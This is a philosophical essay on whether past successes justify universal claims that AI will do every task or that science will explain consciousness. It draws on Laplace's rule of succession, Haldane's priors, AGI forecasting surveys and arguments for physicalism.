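# Inferring from past successes that science or AI will succeed at everything

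## The universal claims and the inferences offered for them

To argue from past success is to infer that the remaining cases will turn out as the earlier ones did. People use such arguments to support some very large claims about what science and artificial intelligence (AI) will eventually achieve.

One of these claims is that a future science will explain consciousness. In the nineteenth century, some leading biologists believed that living things contain a vital force that physics and chemistry could not explain. Their successors explained metabolism and heredity in chemical terms, and biologists stopped looking for the force. The argument is that consciousness seems as mysterious now as life did then, so science will explain it too.

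Some people make the same kind of inference about AI. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and another beat one of the best Go players in 2016. AI systems now write software and prove new theorems. These people conclude from this record that AI will do every task that a person does by thinking.

### Counting cases

The simplest inference of this kind, which philosophers call enumerative induction, is that every observed A is B, so the next A, or every A, is B. The instance class is the class of As being generalized over, such as ravens, natural phenomena or cognitive tasks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* distinguishes the two possible conclusions. A universal generalization, such as "all ravens are black", covers every member of the class, and one white raven refutes it. A next-case inference, or "singular predictive inference" in the entry's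 terms, concludes only that the next raven will be black. On a view that the entry traces to John Stuart Mill and Rudolf Carnap, this weaker inference is the basic one, and people can reason from past cases to the next without first generalizing.

The conclusion of the opening argument about AI is a universal generalization, while the conclusion of the one about consciousness is about a single case. There, "science will explain everything" is only an intermediate step, which the argument's defenders could drop. But consciousness is an odd "next case", since people ask about it precisely because it looks unlike the cases that science has already explained.

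David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that no reasoning can justify either kind of inference. Both assume that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Nobody can prove that assumption by deduction, since nature could change its course tomorrow without contradiction. And anyone who defends it by pointing out that nature has been uniform so far is already using induction. Philosophers still argue about how to answer Hume. But his problem applies as much to the prediction that the sun will rise tomorrow as to the prediction that machines will do every task, so it gives no reason to trust one induction more than another. The narrower question here is whether these inductions are good if any are.

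Nelson Goodman showed in the middle of the twentieth century that the narrower question is hard too. An object is "grue" if someone observes it before a fixed future date, say 1 January 2036, and it is green, or if nobody observes it before that date and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined is green, and therefore also grue. So "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" have the same number of favourable instances and no exceptions, yet they predict different colours for an emerald first dug up in 2037. Nearly everyone trusts the first prediction, and the number of instances cannot be the reason, because it is the same for both.

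Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" doesn't make it a trick word, because whether a definition needs a date depends on which words one starts with. If "bleen" means blue if first observed before 2036 and green otherwise, then someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define "green" as grue if first observed before 2036 and bleen otherwise. Goodman and W. V. Quine agreed that only some properties are projectible, meaning that observed instances of them support claims about unobserved ones. Goodman thought "green" qualifies because of its long history of successful predictions, while Quine appealed to natural kinds. In a plainer example of Goodman's, one piece of copper that conducts electricity is a reason to expect the next piece to conduct, but one man in a room who is a third son is no reason to expect the next man there to be one.

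AI's record may fit more than one ordinary description, even without words like "grue". Suppose that every task machines have mastered is a cognitive task whose results someone could easily check. One could generalize from this record to all cognitive tasks, or only to tasks whose results are easy to check, which would leave out some cognitive tasks. More successes that fit both descriptions would not help anyone choose between them.

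Two other kinds of inference do not rest on counting cases. Trend extrapolation forecasts a measured quantity by continuing the curve of its past values. For example, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, found that AI models' success on text-based work tasks of about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. They projected 88% to 97% success on most text-based tasks by 2030 if the trend persists. An argument from mechanism bases its prediction on what causes the successes and whether the same cause operates in the cases still to come. A physicist who knows why electrons move freely through copper needs to test very few pieces to predict that the next one will conduct.

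### What "every" and "future" can mean

"AI will do every task" is ambiguous. Write D(s, x) for "system s does task x", and read ∀ as "for every" and ∃ as "there is". Then the sentence can mean either of these:

- ∀x ∃s D(s, x): for each task, some future system will do it.
- ∃s ∀x D(s, x): one future system will do every task.

The second claim implies the first, but not vice versa. Every human profession has people who practise it well, but nobody practises them all. Similarly, a collection of specialized programs, such as one for chess and another for predicting protein shapes, could grow until it covered every task without any single program being general. Successes by separate programs are therefore instances of only the first claim. Supporting the second by counting would require counting systems instead of tasks, and showing that each new system can do more tasks than the last.

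A claim about today's methods restricts s to systems built roughly as current ones are, by training large neural networks on a great deal of data. A person can believe that some machine will one day do every task and still doubt that this approach will produce it. The choice of reading also changes how long the record of past successes is. Deep Blue, the 1997 chess computer, worked mainly by searching through enormous numbers of positions, so its victory belongs in the record for machines in general but hardly at all in the one for neural networks.

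The same readings apply to theories. "For each phenomenon, some future theory will explain it" is weaker than "one future theory will explain everything", and neither implies that present theories are enough. The history of science gives reason to doubt that they are. Nineteenth-century physics could not explain why atoms form chemical bonds, and the explanation required quantum mechanics. Anyone who cites this success as a reason to expect an explanation of consciousness should also accept that the explanation may need concepts that nobody has yet.

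A claim that some future system will do each task, with no deadline, is very hard to refute. If machines fail at a task for fifty years, a defender can reply that the right system has not arrived yet, and no finite run of failures contradicts that reply. One raven that isn't black refutes the claim that all ravens are black, but nobody can produce such an exception here. The fact that no system does a task today doesn't show that no system ever will.

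This also undermines the evidence for the claim. If people count each success as a favourable instance and each failure as "not yet", they will record only favourable instances, whether or not the claim is true. People who argue that science will explain everything count unexplained phenomena as "not yet" in the same way.

A proof of impossibility could still refute such a claim, and one already exists for the most sweeping version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no method can tell all the truths of elementary arithmetic from the falsehoods. If telling them apart counts as a cognitive task, then no computer program will ever do every cognitive task. Defenders can avoid this result by limiting the claim to tasks that people can do, since people have no such method either. But the need for that limit shows that "every" must have a stated range before anyone can assess the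 claim.

A prediction is much easier to test when it has a deadline. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive during 2027. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. By January 2028 people will be able to say whether that happened. A miss would count against the forecasters, even though they said only "likely" and assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much.

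A predicted date is much less useful when the predicted event is undefined. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" (artificial general intelligence). In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Lee (2026) objects that the report never defines AGI, so it is unclear how to grade the prediction a year later.

### How strongly definitions word "all"

Definitions of AGI differ a lot in how much they include. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". Both definitions allow exceptions, possibly thousands in OpenAI's case and an unspecified number in Bostrom's.

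The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts and practised forecasters, defines AGI more exactly in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). AGI must be a single commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. This definition excludes physical work and doesn't require success at every non-physical task.

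A record of successes can support the "most" wording far better than the "every" wording. If researchers tested AI on a fair sample of tasks and it passed nearly all of them, they would have good evidence that it can do most tasks, but no direct evidence about the rare task it might fail. Someone could therefore be right to expect AGI soon in OpenAI's sense and still have no good reason yet to believe the universal claim. It is easy to move from one claim to the other because both use the name "AGI".

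### Asking experts about every task and every occupation

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI venues four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, in which 2,778 researchers took part. It included two forms of the universal claim. One question, which 1,714 people answered, was about "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other, which 774 answered, was about "full automation of labor", when for any occupation people could build machines that carry it out better and more cheaply than human workers. The second is plainly the "for each" reading, because it doesn't require a single system that can do every job. Both questions excluded work in which being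 human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's pairs and averaged the curves. The averaged forecast reached 50% in 2047 for every task and in 2116 for every occupation.

That order looks backwards. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, and full automation should come no later. Yet in the 2016 and 2022 waves, full automation was also forecast more than sixty years after machines could do every task.

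Grace and colleagues say they do not know why respondents gave a later date for automating all occupations than for "every task". The question about occupations told respondents to think about feasibility and not adoption, though Grace and colleagues allow that some may have misread it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Grace and colleagues also suggest that the preceding questions may have affected the answers, which is more relevant to universal claims. Respondents first had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last, so they had to look for exceptions. If this pushed the date back, the earlier date for "every task" partly reflects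 people not having thought about the hard cases. The survey cannot confirm this, because the questions also differed in other ways. For example, only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.

The exact years deserve little weight, partly because they depend on how the question was asked. Respondents who named a year for each of several fixed probabilities gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years gave it a 50% chance within 34 years. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting and combining the answers also takes judgement. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

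Since the 2023 wave, AI Impacts has released results from its 2024 wave in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and it sums up the new timing as "sooner than we thought".

The Forecasting Research Institute polled its panel in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050. Multiplying the 80% by the 50% chance that a median implies gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050. A system could count as AGI in this poll and still fail at a tenth of the tasks in every occupation.

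Forecasts like these may well underestimate the pace of progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected less than happened, and that superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) had expected even less. But these errors were about pace, and a forecaster who expects the next milestone too late can still be right that some task will stay beyond AI's abilities.

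## How much probability a run of successes gives to "all"

Counting cases works best when the cases are alike. Suppose someone has a sack of 1,100 seeds of the same kind, plants 100 of them at random, and all 100 sprout. The planter can calculate the probability that the other 1,000 will all sprout too, but the answer depends on what the planter believed about the seeds before planting any. Two reasonable starting beliefs give answers of 9% and 99%.

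### Laplace's rule

The first answer comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Let p be the chance that a seed of this kind sprouts. Laplace began by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For any given p, the probability that n seeds in a row sprout is pⁿ, and averaging pⁿ over all values of p gives 1/(n + 1). So before any planting, the probability is 1/2 that the first seed sprouts, 1/3 that the first two sprout, and 1/101 that the first hundred all sprout.

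The rest is division. To find the probability of another success after n successes, divide the probability of n + 1 in a row by the probability of n in a row:

P(next one succeeds) = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

The same step for the next m cases gives:

P(next m all succeed) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After 100 seeds have all sprouted, the probability that the next one sprouts is 101/102, or about 99%, but the probability that the next 1,000 all sprout is 101/1,101, or about 9%. After any run of n sprouted seeds, the probability that the next m all sprout falls towards zero as m grows, and it is one half when m is n + 1.

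A thousand independent events, each with about a 99% chance, would all happen only about 0.005% of the time. Laplace's 9% is much higher because each new success raises the planter's estimate of p.

Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, recounts how Laplace applied the rule to his own example, the sunrise. He took recorded history to be 5,000 years long, or 1,826,213 days, and offered odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise tomorrow. By the same reasoning, the probability that it will rise every day for the next 4,000 years is only 56%. People have mocked the sunrise bet ever since, a little unfairly, because the rule is meant for someone who knows only the number of past successes, and Laplace added at once that the odds are far higher for anyone who understands what makes the sun rise.

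### Broad's bag of counters

Laplace's calculation assumes an endless supply of cases, but a sack holds a finite number of seeds. In 1918 the English philosopher C. D. Broad worked out the finite version in *On the Relation between Induction and Probability*, using a bag of N counters. He treated the N + 1 possible numbers of white counters, from 0 to N, as equally likely at the start. If the first n counters drawn are white, the next is white with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), as in Laplace's rule, whatever N is. The probability that all N are white is (n + 1)/(N + 1). For the seeds, this is again 101/1,101.

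Broad thought this defeated the attempt to support laws of nature by counting. The crows that anyone has looked at are a minute part of all the crows that have lived or will live, so the probability that all crows are black is "vanishingly small". Even that assumes a "fair selection", in which every crow was equally likely to be observed. Actual observations don't meet this condition, since no one can have observed next century's crows, and people who had seen only white swans had not seen Australia's black ones. Broad proved that an unfair selection can only lower the law's probability. He thought counting could support predictions about the next few cases if the selection was fair and the things counted did not change.

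The English mathematician Augustus De Morgan had reached the same result in 1847, using the same numbers. If 100 cases have gone one way and 1,000 remain, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the rest going that way too. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession*, quote De Morgan's comment that this is "at variance with all our notions", although as rational as anything else in the theory. He explained the conflict by saying that people hardly ever reason from the count alone. They already believe that nature follows uniform laws, so one instance of something new can persuade them as much as many instances would persuade someone without that belief.

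De Morgan therefore called the calculated probabilities minima, which other knowledge could raise. But other knowledge can also lower them, so they are not minima. A planter who knows that the merchant's sacks usually contain a few dead seeds should put the chance that all 1,000 sprout below 9%.

### Giving "all" a probability of its own

The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys called Broad's result "preposterous", complaining that it meant nobody could ever be reasonably sure that apple trees would always bear apples. *J. B. S. Haldane’s Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2015) describes how this complaint led to Jeffreys's work on induction with the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch.

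The result is low because of the prior probability, which is the probability someone gives to a claim before counting the evidence at hand. The seemingly neutral assumption that every possible number of good seeds is equally likely gives "all of them are good" a prior of only 1 in 1,101, because there are 1,101 such numbers. The hundred successes multiply that by 101, which raises it to only 9%. In an endless class, the same assumption gives a prior of zero, which no run of successes can raise. Zabell points out that someone who starts with a prior of zero has ruled out the universal claim in advance.

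Wrinch and Jeffreys at first accepted Broad's conclusion for laws without exceptions. In *On Some Aspects of the Theory of Probability* (1919), they wrote that experience alone could not make such a law reasonably probable and that "some further datum is required". In their papers of the next few years, they supplied one by giving the law its own prior probability, which does not shrink as the class gets bigger. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane turned this idea into a formula.

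Take the universal claim to be that every seed of this kind sprouts, and call its prior k. If the claim is true, n successes in a row are certain. If it is false, suppose that Laplace's assumption holds and every value of p is equally likely. Then n successes in a row have a probability of 1/(n + 1). The successes are therefore n + 1 times as probable if the claim is true, and seeing them multiplies its odds by n + 1. Statisticians call this multiplier the Bayes factor. Turning the odds back into a probability gives:

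P(all, after n successes) = k(n + 1)/(kn + 1)

When k is 1/2, this is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Laplace gave that fraction as the probability that the next case will succeed, but here it is the probability that every case will. The table shows the probability that every seed will sprout, given that a hundred have, for four different priors.

| Prior for "all" | "All" after 100 successes | Next 1,000 all succeed | Next one succeeds |
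|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Laplace) | 0% | 9.2% | 99.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.2% | 17.5% | 99.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 50.5% | 55.0% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 2 (Haldane) | 99.0% | 99.1% | 99.99% |

The third column is higher than the second because the next 1,000 seeds could all sprout even if some seed elsewhere would not.

The planter's prior barely affects the prediction about the next seed, but it largely determines the probability of "all". Haldane pointed out that with enough successes the probability of "all" approaches 1 for any prior above zero. But it takes about a thousand successes to raise a prior of 1 in 1,000 to even odds, and about a million to do the same for a prior of 1 in a million. So the prior matters most where successes are few, or where people disagree about how many separate successes a record contains.

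The multiplier n + 1 also depends on what we assume about the success rate if the universal claim is false. Laplace's assumption allows that most seeds might fail, and a hundred successes count heavily against that. But a doubter may think that 99 seeds in 100 sprout and still deny that all do. Wagenmakers and colleagues give a more general multiplier, n/α + 1, where a larger α means that the doubter expects more successes. For a doubter who expects about 99% of seeds to sprout (α = 99), a hundred successes only double the odds of "all", because both sides expected nearly all those seeds to sprout. A prior of 1/2 then rises to 67%, compared with 99% under Laplace's assumption.

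In *Pure Induction*, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1920) set two conditions for inferring a generalization from past cases. The generalization must have some probability from another source, and there must be a real chance that the next case would contradict it if it were false. A test that an AI system would pass whether or not AI can do everything adds no support to the claim that it can.

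Keynes thought the prior probability usually comes from analogy, or how closely the circumstances of the old cases resemble those of the new one. He thought this resemblance matters more than the number of cases in most scientific arguments. If he was right, two people can agree on every item in a record of successes, do the arithmetic correctly, and still disagree completely about how probable "all" is. More counting may not settle their disagreement for a very long time, so they would do better to argue about the prior.

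### Carnap's zero and Hintikka's alternative

Rudolf Carnap hoped to derive inductive probabilities from general principles instead of from a prior that somebody picks. One principle, which the Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson had found earlier, is that the probability that the next case has a given outcome depends only on how many cases there have been and how many of them had that outcome. As Wagenmakers and colleagues explain, Carnap's system gives every universal law about an infinite class a probability of zero, both at the start and after any run of successes.

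Critics counted this against the system. Carnap had a partial defence if, as mentioned earlier, inferring the next case is the basic kind of inference. A gardener with one packet of seeds doesn't need to know that every such seed in history will sprout. But this defence doesn't help someone arguing for the universal claim itself.

In the 1960s the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka loosened the principle by letting the prediction also depend on how many different kinds of outcome have turned up so far. If a hundred seeds have been tried and all have sprouted, the claim that all seeds sprout can then have a positive probability, which grows with each success and drops to zero once a seed fails. Mathematically, this amounts to setting aside some prior probability for universal claims, as Wrinch and Jeffreys had done. The loosened principle does not fix how much to set aside, so we again have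 to choose a prior.

### What one failure does

Suppose the planter tries a 101st seed and it fails. With Haldane's prior, the probability that every seed sprouts falls from 99% to zero, and no number of later successes can raise it. The probability that the next seed sprouts barely changes. Laplace's rule divides the number of successes plus one by the number of trials plus two, which gives 101/103, or 98%. Haldane's prior gives the same figure, because once the universal claim is ruled out, only Laplace's assumption is left.

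The claim that "nearly all" such seeds sprout can also remain likely, depending on what share counts as nearly all. On Laplace's assumption, the probability that at least 95% sprout falls from 99.4% to 96.6%, while the probability that at least 99% do falls from 64% to 27%.

Wrinch and Jeffreys used this difference in their reply to Broad. They observed that people who call all crows black know about albinos, and really infer only that very few crows are some other colour. A large sample can support that much under almost any prior, provided that every member of the class was equally likely to be drawn. The sample can be a tiny part of the class, as in a modest poll of a large country, because the likely error depends mainly on the size of the sample. The same reasoning explains why a record of successes supports "most" far better than "every".

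All this assumes that the planter records the failure and does not put it down as "not yet".

### When the order of the cases matters

Each of these rules treats the cases as exchangeable, which means their order and identity make no difference to the probabilities. For example, two successes followed by a failure must be as probable as a failure followed by two successes. Johnson stated this condition in 1924, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti built a theory of induction on it in the 1930s.

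Critics of Laplace had long asked why watching nature should resemble drawing balls from an urn. Zabell credits Johnson and de Finetti with the answer that the comparison holds to the extent that someone judges the cases exchangeable. De Finetti proved that anyone who judges an endless series exchangeable must assign probabilities as if each case had the same unknown chance p of success. Unless that person ruled out some values of p beforehand, a long enough record will move their expectations towards the observed frequency.

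Zabell regards this as a solution to Hume's problem, but the result, though impressive, seems to leave Hume's question unanswered. Anyone who judges tomorrow's cases to be exchangeable with yesterday's has already assumed that the date makes no difference, and Hume had asked for a reason to assume that. The theorem also doesn't determine which descriptions to use. Someone who expects emeralds found in 2037 to be green because earlier ones were green has treated emeralds as exchangeable with respect to "green", and cannot consistently learn from them in the same way with respect to "grue".

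Number theory has a famous example of a long, misleading run of successes. A standard estimate of the number of primes up to x is the logarithmic integral, li(x), which is roughly the area under the curve 1/ln t up to x. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is slightly too high, at about 78,628. It is also too high in every other case anyone has computed from x = 2 onwards, and mathematicians have verified this for every x up to 10¹⁹. With a prior of 1/2 and 10¹⁹ successes, Haldane's rule would put the chance of any exception at about 1 in 10¹⁹. Yet J. E. Littlewood had proved in 1914 that there are infinitely many exceptions. Later work showed that the first comes somewhere before 1.4 × 10³¹⁶, far beyond any direct count of primes.

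The sample was enormous, but mathematicians had checked the small numbers first, and larger numbers can behave differently. The estimate exceeds the true count by about √x/ln x on average, and the gap swings around that average. Relative to the average gap, the largest swings grow without limit, but only about as fast as log log log x, so the numbers a computer can reach all behave alike. Someone who knew this would not treat a number near 10³¹⁶ as exchangeable with the numbers below 10¹⁹.

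The conclusion "nearly all" is much better supported here than "all". In 1994 Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak calculated, using assumptions that nobody had proved at the time, that the exceptions make up less than one in a million of all numbers if larger numbers get proportionally less weight.

Wagenmakers and colleagues illustrate Haldane's rule with Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers had confirmed this for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸. But the checks started with the smallest numbers, which may not be representative of the rest. AI's past successes may also be unrepresentative if the tasks it mastered first were the easier ones.

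### Counting the years without AGI

Forecasters have applied these rules to AI, using a record of failures instead of successes. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked how likely someone should think AGI was by 2036 if they knew little more than that researchers had been trying to build it since 1956 without success. Davidson defined AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

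The simplest version treats each calendar year as a trial. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 years in a row without AGI. Laplace's formula for the next m cases then gives a probability of 65/81, or 80%, that the next 16 years will also pass without AGI, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson did not believe this figure. In 1956 the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial. It falls to 83% if trials last two years and rises to 99% if they last a month. These figures differ only because each calculation gives AGI an even chance in the first trial, which is a bolder assumption when the trial is shorter.

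*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives a similar example about earthquakes. After a decade without one, a seismologist who treats the decade as a single trial puts the chance of another quiet decade at 2/3, while a colleague who counts ten yearly trials gets 11/21. Sevilla and Erdil propose a formula that does not depend on how finely time is divided. After T years without the event, the chance of t more such years is 1/(1 + t/T). For Davidson's 64 and 16 years, this again gives 80%. But Sevilla and Erdil say the formula is a poor guide when there is good reason to expect a long wait. It also does not show whether years are the right thing to count. When Davidson kept the even chance for the first trial but counted researchers' working years, or percentage increases in the total of those years, the probability of AGI by 2036 ranged from 14% to 71%.

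Davidson's remedy was to choose the starting probability from outside knowledge, such as how long other ambitious technologies had taken. Davidson settled on a 1 in 300 chance of AGI in the first year, but considered anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 reasonable. In the preferred version, a first-trial chance of 1/N becomes 1/(N + n) after n failures, and Laplace's rule is the special case where N is 2. A starting chance of 1 in 300 gives only a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. The choice of trial still mattered, since counting research effort raised the central figure to 8% and counting the computing power used to develop AI raised it to 15%. Both were growing fast, so the coming years would contain many more trials. Combining these approaches, with some weight on AGI being impossible, Davidson arrived at about 8%, and other plausible choices gave anything from 1% to 18%.

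Those numbers are now dated, and many of the 2026 forecasts described earlier put AGI much sooner. Davidson pointed out the method's main weakness at the time, which is that it doesn't account for how close AI has come to the goal. It counts 2020 as a failure just like 1957, although by 2020 computers had beaten the best human players at chess and Go. Laplace's rule can be applied either to the years without AGI, which form an unbroken run of failures since 1956, or to the tasks that machines have mastered, which form a long run of successes over the same decades.

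## The argument that science will explain the mind because it has explained so much else

The history of science can also look like a run of successes or failures, depending on what one counts. Chemical reactions, heredity and the motions of the planets all once seemed to need principles of their own, but scientists later explained them in physical terms. Physicalists, who hold that everything is physical or physically realized, take this record as a reason to think that the mind is physical too. But scientists also gave up many theories that had once worked well, and other philosophers take that as a reason to doubt current theories.

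### The record outside the mind

Melnyk (2007), in *A Case for Physicalism about the Human Mind*, gives an especially clear version of the physicalist's argument. It depends on the idea of being "physically realized". Fundamental physics has no term for kidneys, yet nobody thinks kidneys are nonphysical. A kidney is just something that filters blood, whatever it is made of. In people, a vast system of particles does the filtering simply by obeying physical laws, so human kidneys are physically realized. Physicalists think that pains, beliefs and decisions are either physical in the narrow sense of belonging to fundamental physics or physically realized, as kidneys are.

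Melnyk then points to strong evidence that chemical, biochemical, cell-biological, histological (tissue-related), physiological, geological, meteorological and astronomical phenomena are all physical or physically realized. Each kind is an instance of the generalization that all phenomena, including mental ones, are physical or physically realized, so each gives that generalization some support. Melnyk traces this reasoning to a 1959 paper by the philosopher J. J. C. Smart.

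The same kind of inference looks ordinary when applied to plants. If botanists discovered that every plant that doesn't eat insects works through biochemistry, they would have some evidence that Venus flytraps do too, even if nobody had examined one yet.

Melnyk rejects the objection that rocks and rivers were always going to turn out physical and so tell us little about minds. He replies that this is hindsight. Each kind of rock might have had its own ingredients, and each animal species its own kind of matter. Aristotle thought that the heavens and the earth had different basic constituents. As late as 1925, C. D. Broad could still plausibly claim that chemical phenomena were something over and above the physics of atoms. Some people resisted the biochemical account of growth and metabolism well into the twentieth century. The attempts to explain these things physically could therefore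 have failed, which is what Keynes required of evidence for a generalization.

William Jaworski's textbook *Philosophy of Mind* has a version that compares explanations, which a blogger lays out in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Mind-Body Physicalism (Part One)* (2011). Physical explanations have beaten non-physical ones on a broad range of subjects, so they will probably do so for the relation between mind and body. Jaworski gives four examples:

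- Magnetism: people once credited magnets with spirits, and physicists now explain them by the electromagnetic force.
- Planetary motion: gravity replaced the gods or intelligences that supposedly moved the planets.
- Life: metabolism and reproduction replaced vital spirits.
- Mental illness: damaged tissue and disturbed brain chemistry replaced possession by demons, at least for many conditions.

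The blogger doubts that anyone explained magnets by spirits, but Aristotle reports that Thales thought magnets had souls. Jaworski's examples differ usefully from most of Melnyk's because in each one people had proposed a non-physical explanation, which a physical one then replaced. Hardly anyone ever proposed a non-physical explanation of sandstone, one of Melnyk's examples.

### Why physiologists matter to the argument

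A third argument starts from the causes of physical movement. Suppose that thirst makes someone reach for a glass. The arm moves because muscles contract, the muscles contract because motor neurons fire, and those neurons fire because others did. In *Philosophical Naturalism*, Papineau (1993) adds the claim that physics is complete, meaning that every physical event has physical causes that determine it, or at least its chances. Physical causes are then enough to account for the arm's movement. But the thirst also caused it, so the thirst must be physical or depend entirely on something physical, unless the movement had two separate sets of causes, each sufficient by itself.

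Someone who rejects this conclusion has to give up one of the premises. Papineau thinks the easiest to give up is that conscious states have physical effects. But giving it up means accepting epiphenomenalism, which implies, for example, that thirst never makes anyone drink, and few people are willing to accept that.

Not everyone in the past believed that physics is complete. Descartes thought that nature conserves the total amount of motion, or mass times speed, but he didn't think that physical laws always settle its direction. The mind could therefore steer particles in the pineal gland without speeding them up. Leibniz objected that momentum, which has a direction, is conserved too. In 1847 Hermann von Helmholtz gave the conservation of energy a general mathematical form and argued that a vital force would allow perpetual motion machines.

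That still left room for a special force in living bodies that took energy from its surroundings and gave the same amount back, so physiologists had to check whether one existed. In the following century they worked out how nerve impulses travel and how muscles contract, and they found only ordinary electrical and chemical forces. In a 2001 article, summarized in The Brains Blog's *Papineau on the Rise of Physicalism*, Papineau argues that the evidence for the completeness of physics built up over centuries and became overwhelming only in the mid-twentieth century. He thinks this explains why physicalism became the dominant view around that time. Spurrett reads the history since the nineteenth century the same way in *The Completeness of Physics* (1999).

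Melnyk imagines that the first surgeons to open human skulls had found them empty or full of blood. Nothing physical in the head would then have been complex enough to explain what people do, and everyone would have had to believe in a non-physical mind.

Papineau's argument seems to me the best of the three, because its induction generalizes much less. Melnyk has to generalize from rocks and kidneys to experiences, while Papineau only has to generalize from the cells that physiologists have studied to other cells of the same sort. He then deduces his conclusion about the mind.

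### "Everything except minds"

How much support the record gives depends partly on how one counts the successes. If Melnyk's eight kinds are eight instances, Haldane's formula raises a prior of 1 in 10 for "all phenomena are physical" to 50%. If a thousand species and minerals each count separately, the formula raises it to 99%. But the instances aren't independent. Once biologists knew that cells consist of ordinary molecules, they had little reason to expect anything different of tissues and organs, so even eight may be too many.

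A more serious problem is that the record fits another generalization equally well: everything except minds is physical. Suppose someone starts by assigning a probability of 20% to physicalism, 20% to this exception for minds, and 60% to views on which something non-mental, such as life, is not physical. If everything non-mental then turns out to be physical, the views in the last group are false, and the first two rise to 50% each. Melnyk is therefore right that the record is evidence for physicalism, whose probability has more than doubled. But the odds between physicalism and the exception for minds have not changed, and more physical explanations of non-mental things would not change them. Descartes, who thought that animals were machines but human minds were not, could have accepted nearly every success on Melnyk's list.

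The plants are different because nobody has a serious theory on which only carnivorous plants lack biochemistry. A botanist would give that exception a tiny prior, so the evidence from other plants settles the matter. Whether minds deserve a similarly tiny prior is what physicalists and dualists disagree about. (Dualists hold that minds, or at least some mental properties, are neither physical nor physically realized.)

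Physicalists can reply that proposed exceptions of this kind have a poor record. People once thought that the heavens and living things were exceptions, and they were wrong about both. Jaworski's four cases are all failed exceptions, and if one treats them as four successes in a row, Laplace's rule gives a 5 in 6 chance that the next proposed exception will fail too. The argument is reasonable, but four cases chosen to make the physicalist's case are a small and hardly random sample. The puzzle about life was also different. It was how organisms grow and reproduce, while the puzzle about consciousness is why any process in the brain should feel like something, so past successes may not carry over.

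Mental illness seems the closest of the four examples, but it gives the argument limited support. If a tumour changes someone's personality, then the mind depends on the brain, but many dualists already accept that.

Critics usually object that the argument begs the question, because it assumes that consciousness is uniform with the rest of nature. Zanotti (2022), in *Consciousness, Neuroscience, and Physicalism*, concedes that physicalists can avoid this charge. The calculation above, for instance, does not assume uniformity, because it starts by giving the hypothesis that minds are an exception an equal chance. But Zanotti still holds that the argument fails, because the justification for its premises does not transmit to its conclusion.

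Fred Dretske's zebra example is the usual illustration of how that can happen. A visitor to a zoo sees a striped animal in the zebra pen and concludes that it is a zebra. It follows that it isn't a mule that the zookeepers have painted. But seeing the animal gives the visitor no reason to rule out a painted mule, which would look the same. The visitor could trust the stripes only because painted mules were already unlikely.

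Zanotti criticizes the argument that materialistic science will eventually account for consciousness because it has succeeded in the past, and that physicalism is therefore true. This argument would fail in the same way as the zebra argument if the past successes supported the prediction only for someone who already had reason to think consciousness is physical. That is at least plausible, because if consciousness isn't physical, science will never produce a correct materialistic account of it, so anyone unsure about physicalism should be about as unsure of the prediction. Melnyk's induction is less vulnerable to this problem because he makes no prediction about future science and infers what mental phenomena are directly from what other phenomena are.

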